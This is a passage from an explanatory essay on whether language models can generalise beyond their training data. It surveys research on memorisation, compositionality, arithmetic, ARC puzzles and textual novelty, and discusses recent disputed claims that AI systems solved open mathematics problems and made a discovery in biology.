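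If the sentence "A is B" is in the prompt, a capable model can still reverse it and easily answer a question about B. Models have difficulty retrieving a fact from their weights when the prompt doesn't resemble the text they learned it from. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact.

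### When a memorised fact becomes usable

Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), examines what allows a model to use a fact it has read. As in their work on capacity, they trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, this time 100,000 of them. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of these people, such as where someone was born, and tested it on the other half. The model had read the biographies of the second group but had never seen a question about them.

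When each person had one biography, repeated many times in the same words, the models memorised the text but answered at most about a tenth of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to over 95% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. The facts and the fine-tuning were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the pre-training text expressed the facts.

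To see why, the researchers used probes, like those that found the game board in Othello-GPT. In models trained on varied versions of each biography, the probes could read a person's birthplace from the model's internal numbers as soon as the name appeared. In models trained on a single version, the birthplace became readable only after much more of the biography. Those models had apparently linked the fact to the preceding sentences instead of the person, and a question about the person doesn't include those sentences.

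When some people had several varied biographies, the models also became much better at answering questions about people with only one. They had apparently learned a general way to store facts about a person, which carried over to others.

This experiment is unusually good evidence about pre-training because Allen-Zhu and Li controlled all of the training data. But the models were small, and the biographies used to train them were far more uniform than real text. The experiment also shows that a model can reproduce a passage without being able to use the information in it, so word-for-word recall is a poor measure of what a model has learned.

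### New combinations of familiar parts

Someone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can follow the instruction "jump twice" without having heard it before. This ability is called compositional generalisation. Lake and Baroni tested it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) using SCAN, a small artificial language whose commands a network must translate into sequences of actions.

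Networks trained on randomly chosen commands got nearly all of the held-out commands right. New networks, trained on the command "jump" only by itself but on other verbs in every kind of combination, got only about 1% of the combinations with "jump" right. Networks also did badly when the test required longer action sequences than those in training.

These were older recurrent networks with no pre-training on general text, so the result is only weak evidence about GPT-style models. Lake and Baroni partly overcame the problem in 2023, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a transformer on many small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. Memorising any one meaning was useless, so the network had to learn to combine the meanings implied by the current examples. On instructions in an invented language, it did about as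 well as people, who were right about 80% of the time. It still failed on outputs longer than those in its training.

A pre-trained model can do better on SCAN with just a few examples in its prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model trained on text and program code. Their prompt contained 14 examples showing how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve these in order. With this prompt, the model got at least 99% of the commands right, even those that required longer outputs. With ordinary step-by-step examples, it got only 16% right.

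The base model therefore had the necessary skills but didn't combine them reliably unless the prompt showed it how. SCAN had been public for four years, so its examples may have been in the training data, but that can't easily explain why the score depended so much on the prompt.

Multiplication is a harder test, because one wrong digit spoils the answer. Dziri, Lu and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but only 4% with four-digit numbers. A three-digit problem needs 9 products of single digits and a four-digit problem needs 16. If the model were equally reliable at each of these and made no other errors, 59% on the first would imply about 39% on the second:

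$$0.59^{16/9} \approx 0.39$$

The actual drop was much steeper. The additions and carries also get harder, which may explain some of this, but the team found another likely cause. They drew each problem as a graph of its steps and looked for parts of the graph in the training data. According to a summary by Mirzadeh and colleagues, complete pieces of the calculation appeared much more often in the training data when the answer was correct. After the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, it was almost perfect on numbers of the sizes used in fine-tuning but failed on larger ones.

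Later work showed that the transformer design allows accurate arithmetic. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained a small version of GPT-2 to write out the steps of a multiplication, then gradually removed the steps from its training examples. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish, Bansal and colleagues changed how a transformer represents the position of each digit. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the model could add 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy.

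Both teams trained their models specifically for arithmetic, so their results show that a transformer can learn a general procedure, but not that it will learn one from pre-training on ordinary text. A current chatbot can write a program to do the multiplication, so a correct product from a chatbot shows little about what its weights can calculate.

### Puzzles built to be unfamiliar

The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, are designed so that prior knowledge helps as little as possible. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles used for official scores aren't public.

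According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. GPT-4o had trained on far more text, so more pre-training seemed to help very little. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, but had also trained it on public ARC puzzles. The best models have since come close to a perfect score.

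ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best score among leading models was 0.50% at release, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026. The March scores seemed to support the claim that language models can't handle unfamiliar games, but the September score contradicts it.

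Both figures come from the standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools to manage what the model keeps in its context. The score therefore depends on the harness as well as the weights. Developers may also have trained on similar games since March, which would make the format familiar even if each game in the test was new.

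### How much credit belongs to pre-training?

A current chatbot's score reflects post-training, long written reasoning and outside tools as well as pre-training, so it is hard to tell how much pre-training contributed. The same is true of recent results in research mathematics.

To make R1-Zero, an experimental model related to R1, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model without first training it on worked solutions. This raised the model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

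However, reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models matched or beat them when both had many attempts. With 256 attempts, a model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once. These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

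This interpretation is disputed. With hundreds of attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer and found that it could solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. The answer probably depends on the task and on how long the later training lasts.

Direct evidence from base models is limited. The results table in *GSM-Symbolic* lists several base models next to their post-trained versions, but many of these pairs have identical scores, which looks like a copying error. GSM1k is more useful. The base and post-trained versions of Mixtral 8x22B had similar gaps between their scores on old and new problems, so post-training doesn't seem to have caused the gap. Phi-2, also a base model, solved more than half of the new problems.

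Even Phi-2 isn't a clean test of learning from ordinary text, because Microsoft trained it partly on textbook-style lessons and exercises written by other language models. Olmo 3 has a similar problem because its base model was trained on worked solutions during midtraining. Developers increasingly include material in pre-training that they would once have saved for later training stages.

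## Do models only recombine what they have read?

When a model solves an unfamiliar problem, critics often reply that it has only recombined what it read. This can mean at least four different things:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Models paste together copied passages | Good text with few long matches in the training data |
| Models arrange known parts in new ways | Failure on combinations that were not in the training data |
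| Models succeed only within the range of their training data | Correct answers well outside that range |
| Models can't form new concepts | A useful idea that nobody had published before |

Arranging known parts in new ways isn't a weakness in itself, since almost every English sentence arranges known words and most mathematical proofs apply known theorems. The other three claims would describe real limits if true, but showing that a model rearranges known parts doesn't establish any of them.

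### The critics' case

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the best-known version of the criticism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using information about which words tend to occur together but "without any reference to meaning". Readers look for an intention to communicate in any fluent text. They argue that a model has no such intention, so the meaning comes entirely from the reader.

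Bender and Koller had illustrated the argument a year earlier, in *Climbing towards NLU*, with a story about a clever octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander and they ask how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

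Current chatbots answer such questions easily, but they may be recalling advice about bears, which is common on the web. Othello-GPT is better evidence against the argument, because its representation of the board shows that a model can learn about something from sequences of symbols that never describe it. Neither that representation nor any amount of original output would show that a model intends to communicate anything.

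In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a compressed image. His main example is a Xerox photocopier that copied a floor plan. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave 14.13 for all three. To save memory, the machine stored similar-looking parts of a page only once, and it had treated the three labels as the same. The copy looked sharp, so the error was hard to notice. Chiang argued that a language model also loses detail and fills the gaps with something plausible.

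Chiang's comparison is partly fair, because training a model to predict text is a form of compression. But he also pointed out that the best way to compress a file full of sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic. He thought GPT-3 hadn't done this, because it did badly with large numbers. That was evidence about one model, and transformers trained specifically on arithmetic have since learned general methods. Chiang also suggested judging a model by whether its developer would train the next model on its output. Many developers now train new models on the output of earlier ones, as was done for Phi-2 and Olmo 3.

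Two of OpenAI's founders raised a different objection in late 2025, in separate interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the GPT-1 paper, said models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably have a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours. Andrej Karpathy said models' excellent recall may hold them back, whereas people remember so little that they have to look for general patterns. When he was writing an unusual program, coding models kept misinterpreting it because they defaulted to the standard methods they had learned from the internet.

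The amount of training data supports Sutskever's view. A child has heard at most 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a contest for models trained on about as much language as a child encounters. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is more than 100,000 times as large. This shows that models learn inefficiently, but a model that learns little from each example could still solve problems that no person has solved, because it trains on so many examples.

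### How much of the text is new?

If models pasted together copied passages, their output would match the training data in long stretches. *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) looked for such matches in text from GPT-2 and several smaller models, using human writing from outside the training data as a baseline. Short word combinations were less novel in the models' text than in the human text, but larger structures, such as the grammatical form of a whole sentence, were at least as novel. The models occasionally copied long passages, some more than 1,000 words long.

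Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) got a different result in *Evaluating n-gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. Text from the Pythia models contained more new sequences of up to four words than human writing did, but fewer new sequences of five words or more. Text was less novel when the model was larger or its settings favored the most probable tokens.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues, in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), measured how much of a text someone could piece together from existing web pages. For a minimum length of $L$ words, the measure is

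$$\text{uniqueness}_L = \frac{\text{words outside every matching stretch of at least } L \text{ words}}{\text{all words in the text}}$$

Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one eight-word stretch that also appears on the web. The sentence is 60% unique if a match must be at least five words long, but 100% unique if it must be at least nine. The team combined the results for a range of minimum lengths into a single score. On average, professional writers scored about two thirds higher than the models. Post-training lowered the models' scores by about 30%, so some of the sameness of chatbot prose comes from post-training, not pre-training.

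Good writers therefore use less familiar phrasing than models do, but people also reuse phrases, often without knowing it. A model that recites a chapter of *Harry Potter* is pasting text, but pasting is wrong as a general account of what models write.

### Too many combinations to have read

A model could avoid copying whole passages and still be unable to combine ideas in ways it hadn't seen. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested for this ability by asking a model to write a short text on a given topic using several skills picked at random from a list, such as using a metaphor or making a particular kind of logical argument. Two language models graded the results, and people checked some of the grades.

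GPT-4 did reasonably well at combining five skills. Yu and colleagues calculate that it probably combined skills in ways it had not seen in training, and describe this as "suggestive of going beyond" the behaviour of a stochastic parrot.

The argument relies on how quickly the number of combinations grows. With a list of 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose four is

$$\binom{1000}{4} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 41.4 \text{ billion}$$

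This number doesn't settle the question, because one example of every combination, at 100 tokens per text, would take 4.1 trillion tokens, and some modern corpora are several times as large. The better argument is that ordinary writing repeats common combinations constantly and never includes many rare ones. With five skills, there are 8.25 trillion combinations, and one example of each would take 825 trillion tokens, 55 times a corpus of 15 trillion.

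The original test used only about 100 skills and about 100 topics. These give over seven billion combinations of five skills and one topic, but a large corpus could contain that many short texts. The conclusion therefore depends on how rare the skills are and how often they occur together, which Yu and colleagues could only estimate.

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) tested the same ability with more control. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined up to three skills. The models got better at combining four or five skills, and at combining skills that were missing from the fine-tuning data. Those skills probably appeared in the pre-training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the models learned new ones. It does suggest that a model can learn to combine skills in general, not just learn specific combinations.

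A person given the same exercise would also combine skills learned separately. On this point, people and models differ in how many skills they can combine and how reliably.

### Inside or outside the data

The claim that models succeed only within the range of their training data needs a definition of "range". A common one treats each example as a point, with one dimension for each number that describes it. The range is then the convex hull, which consists of every weighted average of the training points:

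$$\sum_i w_i x_i, \quad \text{where } w_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The convex hull of a set of points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. A model interpolates when it makes a prediction for a point inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates when the point is outside.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in more than 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies inside the hull. A point inside the hull must at least lie between the lowest and highest training values in every dimension, and even that does not guarantee it is inside. With 100 random training points, a new point from the same source has a 99/101 chance, or about 98%, of falling within that range in any one dimension. The chance drops to about 14% for 100 independent dimensions and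 about 1 in 500 million for 1,000.

Adding training data only slowly raises the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, for points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, this becomes likely only with about 11 trillion training points. Even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

If "range" means the convex hull, models routinely succeed outside it, but this is weak evidence that they do more than recombine what they have read. A program that gave each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph would also be extrapolating by this definition, and so would a person looking at a new street. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but only to a limited extent. Two photographs of cats can differ in thousands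 of small ways without being different in kind. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that the usual definition of extrapolation is a doubtful guide to how well a model generalises.

People who say that a model can't go beyond its training data usually mean that it can't solve a new kind of problem, or one that needs an idea nobody has had. Unsolved research problems are a more direct test of this claim.

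### Solutions that turned out to be old

A research problem is a good test only if it really is unsolved. Many recent claims concern problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

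It had found them in published papers. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", because "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts. Finding those papers was useful, since the literature is scattered and its terminology varies, but the model had not discovered new solutions.

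Others made similar mistakes. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that he and Liam Price had used a language model to solve problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had solved it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The model may have recalled the old result or rediscovered it, as mathematicians sometimes do. In January 2026, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that, in a search through 700 problems marked as open, it had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine.

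### A fixed test on open problems

AI companies' announcements leave out how many problems a model failed to solve, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that also counts failures. Bloom selected 68 of the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

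In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. It disproved one statement with a counterexample for $218 and proved another for $247. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five of the 68 at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts, so a single failure doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem.

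Nobody knew a solution to any of these problems when Epoch AI made the test, so recalling a finished proof can't explain the successes. The models did have plenty of known mathematics to build on, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers among their tools. Human mathematicians had access to the same literature but had not solved the problems.

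A score of 3% also understates the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's model solved another Erdős problem in May 2026. The written proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI.

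### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63% of these and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The company published results for about 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems it had given the model. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

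About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains of an earlier set of results. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the new results. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that he ran all the released Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, but this checks their logic, not whether they address the right problems.

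In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

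Results without a Lean proof are less certain. The first three withdrawals came a day after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

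If most of the results hold up, the model can solve hundreds of problems whose solutions were not in its training data. It is harder to tell how much its proofs differ from existing ones. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see what hints the model was given for the rest. Human mathematicians also build on recent papers, but according to Scientific American, experts who read an earlier set of ten results from Astra found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

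### Did Claude discover an enzyme system?

An unpublished finding may not be new to a model if the people who discovered it have discussed it with a chatbot. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a novel enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of Claude, each working on its own tasks, spent 21 hours searching a database for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One copy found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking version of the enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system on which a common method of gene editing is based.

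Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its work, but it had shared key findings with Claude while using it for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

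NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and notes that earlier research had already identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims only the repeating pattern as new. Outsiders would struggle to settle the dispute by testing Claude, because methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data work badly when the text appeared only once. Anthropic has also not published the exact prompts its scientists gave the agents.

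If Anthropic's account is right, Claude found the pattern independently, although Mestre's group had found it first. The agents would still have worked from known material, as a biologist would, because they searched existing gene sequences for a known type of enzyme. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that outside experts consider the finding early and incremental. Nobody has yet shown what the system does.

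OpenAI faces a similar accusation over Navier–Stokes. ACS Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denies this. Alpöge works for Anthropic, a competitor. Until the companies release better records, neither case is good evidence for or against a model's originality.

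### Known tools and new ideas

The May 2026 result is clearer. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$, and most mathematicians believed him. OpenAI's model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a leading mathematician, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation".

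The model used existing algebraic number theory in a way that experts had missed for 80 years. Mathematicians soon improved the result. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture by Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine. A method that people can take from one proof and use in another is at least close to a new concept. Many human breakthroughs also consist of applying the tools of one field to another.

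The proof of a result about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, relies more on one person's earlier work, the techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory "exists", meaning that its equations are mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists that OpenAI had convened accepted the proof in November. The physicist Edward Witten believes that with "ten Balabans", people would have finished the work by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The second half of the problem, known as the mass gap, has no such foundation, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved it soon, that would be much stronger evidence of new ideas.

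In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The zeta function has some well-understood zeros (points where it equals zero), and the hypothesis states that all the others lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the others, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic says that Claude drew on decades of earlier research. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

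Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* presents a transcript in which one copy of Claude assigns another a method for limiting how many zeros can lie off the line. The second copy finds that the method does not work, then uses the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. This is some evidence that the model does more than follow a plan from its prompt, although Anthropic chose and annotated the transcript, which omits the model's written reasoning.

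On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found while working with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement. Alpöge had set the direction of the research but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the breakthrough came from combining several existing methods, and Claude proposed key ideas for combining them. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* gives one example, Claude's choice of how many times to repeat a particular construction.

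Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains a new concept, because nobody fully understands it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, but that a 265-page explanation for human readers was still incomplete in late November. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight to count as one. That dispute is about what mathematics is for and doesn't affect whether the model found something missing from its training data.

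Some sceptics now focus on who asks the questions. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors drew on several areas of mathematics and developed some of their own, but they first had to ask whether this was possible. He believes that current models would not have known to ask. All the famous problems in this section came from people, which fits his view. However, several mathematicians suspect that the model itself came up with some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, according to Infobae. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, which are very specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.
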